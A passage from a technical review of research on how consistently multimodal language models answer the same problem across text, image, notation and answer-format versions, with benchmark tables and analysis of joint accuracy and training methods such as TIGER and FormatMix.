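| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.7% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.0% | 54.4% | 44.6% |

For GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the plain rendering already gives most of the gain, so the realistic look of the pages can explain only about 5 or 6 points. Something else must have lowered the scores on typed text. The advantage of images also depends on the scoring method. GPT-5 judged the answers to produce these accuracies. On a score based on shared words, GPT-5.2 improves only from 25.6 with text to 29.6 with real pages, and InternVL3-8B falls from 17.8 to 13.1.

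The Wikipedia questions give a different result. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.0% on typed passages, 85.5% on screenshots of the real articles and at least 95.5% on plain renderings. However, there are only 100 questions, and the screenshots don't always contain the same text as the typed passages. In the paper's example, about the names of the French and Indian War, the wording differs between the two. Some of the drop on screenshots may therefore come from differences in the text.

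### Does an artefact of prompting count as instability?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the reported gaps come more from how developers train models to respond to images than from a basic limit on reading pixels. The gains from one added sentence support this, at least for word problems. But changing the rendering does not always remove the gap. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) compares typed mathematics problems with square, colour-inverted pictures of them. Four models scored 7 to 13 points lower on the pictures. They scored 4 to 12 points higher on text extracted from the pictures than on the pictures, so misreading explains only part of the loss. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) likewise reports that overall changes in presentation had only minor effects, and that models used pictured text differently from typed text even when they could transcribe it almost perfectly.

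Instability caused by the prompt still affects users. Someone who photographs a word problem and asks for just the answer gives the model much the same prompt as this experiment did. If Qwen3-VL-8B gets it wrong, that user is left with a wrong answer, even if asking for steps might have produced the right one. A developer, however, can add a request for steps to every prompt.

Other artefacts matter only to some users. If Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave correct answers in the wrong layout, a person could still read them, but software that looks for the tags would miss them. A drop in accuracy from handwriting affects people who photograph their notes but not those who send screenshots.

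Qwen3-VL-8B's 30.7% is therefore a fair estimate of its reliability with that prompt but a poor estimate of its ability to solve pictured problems. The 87.0% it scored when asked for steps is a better estimate of that ability. Not every model depends so heavily on the prompt. InternVL3.5-8B scored between 94.5% and 95.6% in each of the five modes, so at least 75.9% of the problems must be ones it solved in all five.

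## Training on problems solved as text but failed as images

Sun and colleagues improved Qwen3-VL-8B by training it on typed problems it had already solved. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (November 2026), Lau, Nguyen and Low use only problems that the same model solves as text but gets wrong as images. They call the method TIGER, for "Text-to-Image Gap-targeted training for Enhanced Reasoning". It clearly improves models' accuracy on problems shown as images, but its effect on how stable their answers are across text and image versions is less clear.

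### Splitting the gap into reading and a remainder

Lau and colleagues first measure how much of the gap between text and image accuracy comes from reading. Like Sun and colleagues, they also have the model solve its own transcription of each image. Together with the text and image accuracies, this score splits the gap into two parts:

> text − image = (text − own transcription) + (own transcription − image)

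The first bracket is the loss from reading. The second is the rest of the loss, which comes from working directly on the picture instead of on the text the model read from it. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Text | Own transcription | Image | Reading part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 0.3 points | 7.5 points |
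| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% | −2.1 points | 13.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% | −1.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% | −0.9 points | 5.5 points |

Three of the models do slightly better from their own transcription than from the original text. A tidier layout could offset some misreadings, so a reading part near zero doesn't mean they misread nothing. But the rest of the gap is much larger than the reading part in every row. Shortened answers don't explain the rest here, because Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about 949 tokens per problem given as text and 985 per problem given as an image.

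The picture seems to lower accuracy even when the model also has the text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% with the typed problem alone and 73.1% with the typed problem and the picture together. When the prompt asked it to describe the picture and then solve the problem in the same reply, it scored 71.2%, hardly better than when it solved the problem directly from the picture.

Some of the remaining errors are in how the model states its final answer rather than in its reasoning. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is asked what power of 4 equals 8. Given the image, it correctly works out that the exponent is 3/2 but gives "4 to the power 3/2" as its final answer, which counts as wrong. Given the text, it does the same mathematics and answers 3/2.

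### 133 of 144 wrong answers

Lau and colleagues also checked, problem by problem, whether Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the image correctly.

| | Image answer right | Image answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcription right** | 351 | 133 |
| **Transcription wrong** | 5 | 11 |

Of the 144 wrong answers, 133 (92%) were on problems the model could transcribe. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly. About 97% of its wrong answers would therefore fall in the top row even if reading had no effect on them. The model also fails about 122 of the 500 problems when they are given as text, and these could account for all but 11 of the 133.

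Misreading accounts for at most half of the extra errors the model makes on images. In the table, the model makes about 22 more errors from images than from text, and only 11 wrong answers follow a faulty transcription. The model transcribes and solves in separate calls, so this limit assumes that it reads the picture equally well in both.

### The same model with the opposite split

Khaki, Singh and colleagues (January 2026) had made a similar comparison in *VisTIRA* on 5,000 problems from NuminaMath, which ranges from routine exercises to olympiad questions. A language model rewrote each problem as LaTeX code, which they typeset as an image.

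| Model | Text | Transcription only | Image | Image and transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 77.5% | 73.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.2% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 63.9% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Khaki and colleagues found a reading part of 5.4 points and a remainder of zero. Lau and colleagues found almost the reverse for the same model, with a reading part of −1.0 and a remainder of 6.5. The most likely reason is that Khaki and colleagues used a separate program, DeepSeek-OCR, for the transcriptions. Their reading part therefore measures that program's mistakes and formatting, and is weak evidence of how well Qwen reads. The two studies also used different problems, so their results don't contradict each other. But this kind of split only diagnoses a model if the model does its own transcribing.

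The figures reported by Khaki and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the gap shrinks as models get larger. GPT-5's gap is 6.0 points, and that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 5.4. On a subset of 814 problems, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B had gaps of only 2.2 and 1.1 points. GPT-5's gap grew to 7.3 points when the researchers blurred and discoloured the images to resemble photographs.

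Their own remedy is to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write and run short Python programs while it solves a problem shown as an image. This raised its accuracy on the rendered problems from 58.8% to 61.0%. They give no text score for the trained model, which limits what can be learned from the result, and TIGER has the same limitation.

### A gap is only the minimum

Lau and colleagues found gaps in newer models too.

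| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |

The gaps are 2 to 3 points on MATH-500 and 4 to 10 on the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond. Relative to the errors a model already makes, however, the gap is larger on MATH-500. Gemma4-31B's error rate rises by about 80% on MATH-500 (from 3.3% to 6.0%) and by about 40% on GPQA Diamond (from 23.9% to 34.0%). There are no scores for these three models answering from their own transcriptions of the images, so their gaps could still come from misreading the images.

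The accuracy gap is also only the minimum share of questions whose correctness changes between text and image, because questions a model gets right only as images offset those it gets right only as text. Gemini's 4.2-point gap on GPQA Diamond could mean that anywhere from 4.2% to 40.2% of the questions change, and Gemma's 10.1-point gap could mean anywhere from 10.1% to 57.9%. GPT-5's 6.0-point gap on NuminaMath is compatible with a joint accuracy anywhere from 53.9% to 73.9%.

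The minimum is least informative when accuracy is low. *TwinICL* (2026) gives models worked examples as text or as images. With 16 examples, the six models scored an average of 20 points lower when the examples were images. The gaps were smaller on tasks about relations, partly because the models were near chance with both text and images on six same-or-different tasks. A model that guessed independently on each version would be right about half the time on both, so there would be no accuracy gap, but it would get one version right and the other wrong on about half the problems.

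### Sorting problems into four groups

To build the training set, Lau and colleagues took about 45,000 text-only mathematics problems with checkable answers and rendered each as an image. The model they planned to train answered both versions of each problem once at temperature 0. They sorted the problems into four groups based on these answers.

| | Image right | Image wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | Left out: little to learn | Used for training |
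| **Text wrong** | Left out: rare | Left out: failure not specific to images |

The model has already solved each problem in the top right cell as text, so it needs no new knowledge to solve the image version, and its text solution can serve as the reference answer. Qwen3-VL-8B had 3,401 such problems, about 7.6% of the total. This is one of the paper's few direct counts of problems that a model solved in only one format. The paper says that problems solved as images but failed as text are rare but gives no number, so the total share solved in only one format remains unknown.

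The model answered each problem only once per form, so some of the 3,401 are probably borderline problems that it could just as easily have failed in text form. A test on InternVL3.5-1B suggests that the sorting helps but isn't essential. The model's average over six image benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 32.8% after training on the sorted problems, and to 30.7% after training on the same number of random ones. The advantage of the sorted problems may also come simply from their difficulty, since the model can solve them but doesn't always. Training on problems that a model solves in one text attempt and fails in another would test this.

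### Reinforcement, imitation and preference

The imitation version (supervised fine-tuning) works like Sun and colleagues' self-distillation: it trains the model to answer the image with the solution it wrote for the text version. The preference version (direct preference optimization, or DPO) also uses the failed answer, and trains the model to make the successful solution more probable relative to the failed one. Both use solutions written before training starts.

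In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes eight new solutions to each picture. A solution earns 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required layout. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the other seven:

> advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight solutions are correct and all eight have the right layout, the average reward is 0.325. The correct solutions get an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. The model can use a different route from its typed solution. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is another reason random problems may help less.

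As a control, Lau and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on the same problems as typed text. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, tested on images throughout, were:

| Training | MATH-500 | BBH | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 51.2% | 30.6% |
| Imitation | 77.1% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 24.1% |
| Preference | 76.9% | 75.4% | 76.6% | 58.0% | 50.2% | 27.8% |
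| Reinforcement, typed | 79.3% | 76.6% | 77.1% | 57.5% | 51.8% | 34.8% |
| Reinforcement, images | 82.4% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 65.8% | 55.3% | 36.3% |

The first two benchmarks consist of text rendered as images, and BBH covers many kinds of reasoning besides mathematics. The other four use ordinary diagrams, charts and scientific figures. In the main experiment, reinforcement learning on images raised all four models' scores on all six benchmarks, although the training images contained only text. It also raised scores by 0.6 to 4.1 points on four other tests, which include charts and spatial questions for robots.

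Imitation and preference training made Qwen3-VL-8B worse on BBH, MathVision and EMMA, and imitation lowered its EMMA score by 6.5 points. Reinforcement learning caused smaller losses, which appear only in the detailed results. When Lau and colleagues applied it to Vision-SR1, a variant of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that already had reinforcement training, accuracy fell from 26.8% to 24.3% on EMMA's mathematics questions and from 35.3% to 32.7% on its physics questions.

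Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11.5 points on MATH-500 images, and training on typed problems alone accounted for 8.4 of them. Most of the gain therefore comes from better problem-solving or better use of the limited reply length, and has little to do with images. Answers could have at most 2,048 tokens in both training and testing, and the untrained model's answers varied so much in length that many probably reached the limit. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, training on typed problems added only 0.2 points and training on images added 6.5.

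### Moving the picture's vectors into the untrained model

Activation patching gives more direct evidence that training changes how a model represents images. Lau and colleagues ran a trained model on an image and copied its vectors for that image into the untrained model, which then generated the answer.

| Source of the image vectors | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.9% | 59.2% |
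| Imitation | 74.0% | 61.8% |
| Preference | 73.9% | 59.2% |
| Reinforcement, images | 75.2% | 63.4% |

With vectors from the reinforcement-trained model, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B solves about as many problems from images as it does from text (75.5%). The part of the model that writes the answer hasn't changed, so the improvement must come from the vectors. This supports the view that the untrained model's own vectors represented the image in a form the rest of the model couldn't use well. The vectors don't account for the remaining 7 points of the trained model's gain.

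The comparison lacks vectors from the model trained on typed problems. If those helped as much, the improvement could not be attributed to training on images. A second, weaker test includes that model and measures how much of a vector lies along directions associated with step-by-step reasoning about text. That share rose from 0.315 to 0.356 with typed training and to 0.377 with image training. The share also correlates with correct answers, but as in Cho and Park's experiments, a signal that predicts success need not cause it.

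### Did joint accuracy rise?

Lau and colleagues compare a trained model's image accuracy with the *untrained* model's text accuracy. By this measure, Qwen3-VL-8B more than closes its gap on MATH-500, scoring 82.4% on images after training against 75.5% on text before. But this means the trained model solves as images at least 6.9% of the problems in the benchmark that the untrained model failed as text. If the trained model now solves these as text too, it has become better at mathematics in both forms; otherwise, they are new inconsistencies, solved as images but failed as text.

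Joint accuracy on MATH-500 was between 46.4% and 70.9% before training. The trained model's text accuracy is unpublished, so we can't calculate a lower bound on joint accuracy after training. Even if it were published, the accuracies alone would prove that joint accuracy rose only if text accuracy exceeded 88.5%. Joint accuracy still very likely rose, because the model was trained on problems it could already solve as text.

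The MathVerse results come closer to settling the question. The benchmark poses each problem in several versions. The text-dominant version includes a full typed description along with the diagram, while the vision-only version puts the whole problem in the image.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text-dominant | Vision-only | Possible joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.5% | 36.9% | 3.4% to 36.9% |
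| After reinforcement learning on images | 73.6% | 59.0% | 32.6% to 59.0% |

The two ranges barely overlap, so joint accuracy rose unless it was near the top of its range before training and near the bottom of its range afterwards. Typed training raised the vision-only score by only 2.3 points, to 39.2%, so the pictures in training clearly mattered here.

A smaller gap alone would not have been good evidence. On MATH-500, Vision-SR1 has a gap of 3.9 points, compared with 5.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it derives from. But it scores only 38.0% from text and 34.1% from images, about 25 points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B in each, so its joint accuracy can't exceed 34.1%. Lau and colleagues ran every MATH-500 problem three times in each form, which gives them enough answers to report joint accuracy for the untrained models and to correct those models' disagreement between forms for rerun noise. For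 the trained models, they would only need to add the typed versions.

### The strongest models of late 2026

Nobody appears to have published joint accuracy over text and image versions for the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Shi's small comparison of GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 gives only accuracy gaps.

*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui et al., 2026) tested several recent models on competition-level chemistry problems, giving each figure either as an image or as a written description. Claude Opus 5 earned 53.8% of the marks with images and 61.5% with descriptions, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 23.2% and 29.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better with images, 48.5% against 46.5%. A description states what a competent reader would extract from the figure, so it may leave the model less to work out. Claude's gap reversed when it answered one part of a problem at a time and received the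 correct result of the previous part, with 64.9% for images and 61.7% for descriptions. These scores are averages of partial marks, so they don't show which parts a model solved both ways.

*Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026), which tested Gemini 3.1 Pro among other models, reports higher accuracy from page images than from text on documents of up to 50 pages.

The closest measure to joint accuracy comes from *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026), which tested ten open models that reason before answering. The models received photographs, charts and rendered mathematics problems, along with text versions of the same evidence. Depending on the model and task, they solved 471 to 973 of 1,000 items in both forms, with and without a true hint in each. Lyu and colleagues then put a false statement about the evidence at the start of the model's reasoning on these items. With rendered mathematics,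 the models still reached the right answer 87% of the time from text and 78% from images. With photographs, the figures were 86% and 50%. A model can therefore solve an item in both forms and still be much easier to mislead in one of them.

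## Instability without images: geometry notations and answer formats

Training models on pictured problems to stabilize their answers is based on the assumption that the pictures cause the instability. Typed versions of the same problem can test this assumption because models process them without the visual encoder.

Renaming the variables in a problem can change a model's answer. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, tested LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in blanks in flexible order instead of writing from left to right. When they renamed the variables in MATH-500 problems, its accuracy rose only from 28.5% to 30.2%, but 17.9% of its answers changed in correctness, with 8.1% becoming wrong and 9.8% becoming right. Repeated runs on identical inputs showed that the wording had an effect beyond the normal variation between runs. Conventional language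 models had the same weakness.

### Geometry in three notations

GeoRepEval, a test by Jawandhia and colleagues, poses 158 problems from Indian school textbooks in three notations. The Euclidean version describes the figure in words, the coordinate version places it on a coordinate plane, and the vector version states it with vectors. Gemini Pro wrote the variants and mathematicians checked them. Eleven models answered each version once at temperature 0. The accuracies below, for six of the models, come from the published counts of right and wrong answers.

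| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | Right in all three | Same answer in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.6% | 77.8% | 72.2% | 66.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.9% | 52.2% | 46.5% | 40.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 55.7% | 44.9% | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.7% | 53.8% | 48.7% | 46.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 20.9% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 17.1% |
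| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9% | 13.9% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 10.1% |

Eight of the eleven models did worst on the vector notation. A model can get each problem right or wrong in each of the three notations, which makes eight possible patterns, and Jawandhia and colleagues publish the counts for every pattern.

| Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
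| Right | Right | Right | 63 | 74 | 16 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 53 | 59 | 59 |

Of the 157 problems in its column, Claude solved 94 in Euclidean form, 82 with coordinates and 73 with vectors. It solved 104 in at least one notation but only 63 in all three, so its result changed with the notation on 41 problems.

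Much of this is because vectors are harder for Claude. It solved only 73 problems with vectors, which accounts for the fall from 94 to 73. The further fall to 63 comes from 10 problems that Claude solved with vectors but missed in a notation it usually finds easier.

Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was almost the same in all three notations, but it often solved different problems in each. Of the 110 problems on which it gave usable answers, it solved 34 in Euclidean form, 33 with coordinates and 33 with vectors, but only 16 in all three. In each notation, more than half of the problems it solved were ones it got wrong in at least one other notation. Each version was run only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

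All three versions have the same answer, but the vector version may be harder because it takes more calculation. The area of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 is ½ × 5 × 12, a single line of arithmetic. In the vector version, the solver has to find two displacement vectors, take their cross product and calculate its length. Jawandhia and colleagues controlled for the prompt's length and density of symbols, and the notation still mattered for eight models, but they acknowledge that they didn't control for the number of steps.

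### Converting to Euclidean form first

Jawandhia and colleagues also had six models rewrite coordinate and vector problems in Euclidean form before solving them. Five of the six improved, some greatly.

| Model | Euclidean | Vector | Right in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% → 95% | 45% → 97% | 39% → 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% → 94% | 46% → 96% | 40% → 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% → 77% | 23% → 78% | 12% → 60% |
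| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% → 87% | 72% → 86% | 66% → 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% → 23% | 13% → 16% | 4% → 3% |

They conclude that the stronger models could already solve the problems and that the notation held them back. The Euclidean results cast doubt on this. Those problems were already in Euclidean form and needed no conversion, yet Gemini gained 37 points on them, compared with 52 on vectors. Conversion can plausibly account for only the 15-point difference. With the new procedure, Claude also solved at least 40 of the 53 problems it had previously missed in every notation, and a weakness in one notation can't explain those failures.

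Something else in the procedure must have helped, perhaps the second call to the model, the different prompt or a difference in scoring. Running two calls without changing the notation would show how much it helped. The rise in joint accuracy also follows partly from the accuracies on the individual forms, since a model that scores 94%, 96% and 96% must solve at least 86% of the problems in all three.

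### One question in four answer formats

Liu and colleagues keep the subject matter fixed and change how the model has to answer. One of their examples gives figures for a small economy and asks for its net exports, which are −50. The multiple-choice version offers 50, −50, 150 and −150. The true/false version asks whether net exports are −50, the fill-in version leaves a blank for the number, and the open version asks for it directly.

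They started with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and kept the 11,842 that language models judged suitable and could rewrite acceptably. Of these, 2,366 form the test set. The rule that a model solves a format by getting two of its three paraphrases right stops a single awkward wording from deciding the result. If a model has an independent chance p of answering each paraphrase correctly, it solves the format with probability

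> 3p² − 2p³

An 80% chance per paraphrase becomes 90% for the format, and a 20% chance becomes 10%.

Liu and colleagues trained the model GLM4-9B on the other 9,476 questions in several ways. Their FormatMix method expands only 30% of the training questions into all four formats and leaves the rest as multiple choice.

| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open | At least one format | All four formats |
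|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| FormatMix, random 30% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| FormatMix, least consistent 30% | 51.1% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 90.2% | 17.8% |
| All questions in four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 92.2% | 19.6% |

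Training on every format raised joint accuracy from 12.1% to 19.6%, or from about 286 questions to 464. That run used about twice as many training examples as the multiple-choice run, so part of its gain could come from the extra data. The two FormatMix runs are a fairer comparison because they used the same number of examples as the multiple-choice run, and they still reached 17.0% and 17.8%.

Joint accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on the weakest format, which is fill-in. Multiple-choice training failed to raise joint accuracy because it improved multiple-choice accuracy by 5.5 points while fill-in accuracy fell by 2.2 points. A developer who tracked only multiple-choice accuracy would have judged this run the best of the five.

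The gains may depend on the test questions resembling the training questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, training on all four formats added only 0.9 points on multiple choice, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true/false. Using a larger model helped more than the training did, since the untrained GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the test questions in all four formats, well above the trained 9B model.

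### Guessing and unequal difficulty

Low joint accuracy over these formats is partly to be expected. Guessing gets a true/false question right half the time, and the two-of-three rule leaves that rate at 50%. The rule cuts the guessing rate on a four-option question from 25% to about 16%, while guessing rarely works on fill-in or open questions. True/false questions can also require less knowledge. If the statement uses a wrong option, such as net exports of 150, the model only has to reject it, without knowing that the answer is −50.

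Guessing also distorts the score that Liu and colleagues call cross-format robustness, which is joint accuracy divided by coverage. A model that guesses at random, independently in each format, gets a four-option question right in at least one format about 58% of the time. The question then counts toward coverage, and the model's wrong answers in other formats count as inconsistency. GLM4-9B's robustness of 15.8% before training is therefore probably too low.

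Fill-in answers give a better starting point because they are hard to guess. The untrained model solved 24.8% of the questions as fill-ins but only 12.1% in all four formats, so it failed about half of the questions it solved as fill-ins when they appeared in some other format, including formats that are easier on average. Neither guessing nor the difficulty of fill-ins explains these failures. Faulty rewriting might explain some of them, since human checkers found that about 8% of sampled rewrites did not preserve the answer. Training on all four formats raised the share of questions solved as fill-ins that the model also solved in the other three formats from 49% to 60%.

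Answer options can also mislead a model that knows the answer. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compares multiple-choice and open versions of questions about recordings. Models succeeded on both versions in 21% of cases, only on multiple choice in 19%, and only on the open version in 6%. Most of the remaining cases were partly right. On one question, all five models gave the right answer without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer from the list.

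Mathematically equivalent versions of a problem can also differ in meaning. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, gave five models algebra problems as stories, as equations and as equations written out in words. Models often got one version of a problem right and another wrong, and having them write code instead of answering directly did not reliably help. In one story, George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3, and takes six hours. The story asks "How far did he go", and the matching equation is x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, which gives the one-way distance, about 15.7 miles. Someone who takes the question to mean the whole trip would answer 31.3 miles, so a wrong answer to the story is not necessarily an algebra mistake.

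Stricter tests avoid most of these objections. For *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 3,600 word problems with numerical answers and no multiple-choice options, then changed only how the quantities were written, such as 0.5 litres or 1/2 litre. Five open systems scored 96.9% to 99.6% on the original versions, but answered every version correctly for 84.8% to 98.1% of the problems. Switching to fractions alone lowered one Qwen3.5-9B system's accuracy from 99.0% to 91.0%. Mistral Small 4 had more trouble with changes of unit, which do add a conversion step. When asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres, it answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

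Even here, the scoring program could have produced a false result. Its first version did not recognise answers such as 1.494 × 10⁴, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7% on problems in scientific notation. When the program accepted those answers, the model scored 98.8%.

Hong and colleagues come closest to comparing equally difficult versions of a problem. They rotated and reflected partly solved Sudoku boards, which leaves every logical step intact. Three diffusion models each solved about 99% of the hardest set in at least one of the eight orientations but only 13% to 24% in all eight. Requiring success in all eight is a severe test, since a model with 75% accuracy on each orientation and independent errors would pass only about 10% of the time. Still, no orientation contains less information or needs more deduction than another, and the models received the boards as text.

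### Stories and grids

In GeoRepEval and FormatMix, the researchers supply every version of a problem. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) have the model help make the second version. Each problem gives the positions of letters in a short story, with statements such as "E is over V", and asks where one letter lies relative to another. The model either reasons from the story or answers from a typed grid. To make the grid, the model extracts the relations from the story and a Python program arranges them.

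These are the results for Qwen3-32B on a random sample of 250 problems.

| | Grid right | Grid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | 143 | 20 | **163** |
| **Text wrong** | 66 | 21 | **87** |
| **Total** | **209** | **41** | **250** |

Accuracy on the 250 problems is 65.2% from text and 83.6% from the grid. Both methods are correct on 143 problems (57.2%), at least one is correct on 229 (91.6%), and only one is correct on 86 (34.4%). If their errors were independent, both would be correct on 54.5% of problems, which is close to the observed 57.2%, so success with one method does little to predict success with the other.

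One reason is that different problems are hard with each method. In a larger test, Qwen3-32B's accuracy from text fell from 94% when the answer took one step to 50% when it took ten, while its accuracy from the full grid fell only from 91% to 80%. However, LLaMA-3.1-70B almost always did at least as well with the grid as with text. Of the 250 problems, it solved 106 from text and missed only 3 of those with the grid.

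The table measures consistency slightly differently from GeoRepEval because the model builds the grids itself and can make errors in them. When Rajpal and colleagues built the grids from the true relations, Qwen3-32B answered every question correctly. Most of its 41 failures with the grid therefore probably began when it extracted a relation incorrectly from a typed sentence. The grid method also used nearly ten times as many tokens as text alone, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Qwen3-32B ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds an unknown amount of noise.

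Typed layouts can cause misreadings that closely resemble visual errors. In one problem, the program drew a correct typed grid, but the smaller Qwen3-8B placed a letter in the second column instead of the third and answered "above" instead of "upper left". If the grid had been an image, the visual encoder would have seemed the obvious cause.

High coverage is also hard to exploit. Rajpal and colleagues wrote a rule that chooses between text and grid by estimating how difficult the problem is and how reliable the text answer is. On 1,000 problems, Qwen3-32B scored 84.4% with this rule and 84.0% by always using the grid. Making the best choice for every problem would have given 91.2%.

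### When to blame the image

In these experiments, models failed problems they had just solved when the only change was a variable's name or the orientation of a typed board. A model that solves a problem as text but fails it as a picture therefore doesn't necessarily have a visual weakness.

None of the three main studies includes a picture of its problems, so they don't show that images are harmless, and their disagreement rates can't be subtracted from those in REST or SEAM, which use other models and questions. Some failures clearly depend on the image, such as Qwen3-VL-8B's 63-point loss on word problems, although a different prompt removes most of that loss.

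To separate the effect of using an image from the effect of rewording, a test needs three versions of each problem: the typed original, a picture of it, and a typed paraphrase of similar difficulty. The model must answer each version several times. If its answers differ between the two typed versions on 2% of problems, but between the original and the picture on 10%, the image causes most of the instability.

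## Stable wrong answers and right answers for unintended reasons

Comparing a model's answers across text and image versions of a problem can't reveal a fault if the answer never changes. The model may make the same mistake in every version, or its answer may not depend on the problem at all. A right answer can also mislead if the model reached it by a method that works only on the version tested.

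### A model that always answers "A"

Suppose a model answers "A" to every four-option question. Researchers give it 100 questions as text and as images, then give it a version of each question with one detail changed so that a different option is correct. In the equation puzzle from the start, for example, changing the 15 in the first clue to 18 changes the answer from 12 to 15.

| Score | Correct options spread evenly | "A" correct for 81 of 100 |
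|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each form | 25% | 81% |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 100% |
| Joint accuracy | 25% | 81% |
| Joint accuracy ÷ coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Answer changes after the edit | 0% | 0% |
| Right before and after the edit | 0% | 0% |

Agreement is perfect in both columns. When errors are scattered, agreement is good evidence of a right answer, as it was for the redrawn charts, but this model's errors are all the same. Accuracy reveals this problem only in the first column. Balanced accuracy, which is calculated separately for each of the four correct options and then averaged, would be 25% in both columns. But a model that guesses from some cue in the wording could still score well on balanced accuracy, so a sound check also needs questions whose answer should change.

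### Sixty-one identical letters

Eye charts for people who can't read letters show Es turned in four directions, and the reader says which way each one points. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested the consumer chat versions of four models on such charts. Four charts each contain 61 Es pointing the same way, and two others mix the directions. The results below are from the default fast mode.

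| Model | Uniform charts given one direction throughout | Accuracy, all E charts | Accuracy, upward chart | Same main direction under two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 92% |
| Claude | 100% | 76.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Grok | 98% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 42% |
| Gemini | 96% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 75% |

Gemini's 43.0% includes the mixed charts, on which it scored 68.1%. On the uniform charts, it scored 11.0% for left, 0.0% for up, 1.4% for down and at least 88.1% for right. If each chart counts equally, its average on the uniform charts is 25% to 28%, and a model that always answered "right" would score 25% on them.

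Uniformity within a chart compares 61 answers about 61 copies of one symbol, all in a single reply to a single image. The model generates each answer with its earlier ones in context, so one wrong direction can easily spread through the whole list. Agreement across forms instead compares answers to the same item from separate inputs. Grok almost always gives every symbol in a chart the same direction, but that direction often changes when the prompt does. Some of this change is probably rerun noise, because two operators using the same prompt got the same main direction from Grok only 50% of the time.

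Claude passes both tests but is still wrong. It misread every E on the upward chart, mostly as pointing down, and read the downward chart perfectly. It gave nearly the same answers for two charts whose correct answers are opposite, and checking for either kind of consistency cannot detect this.

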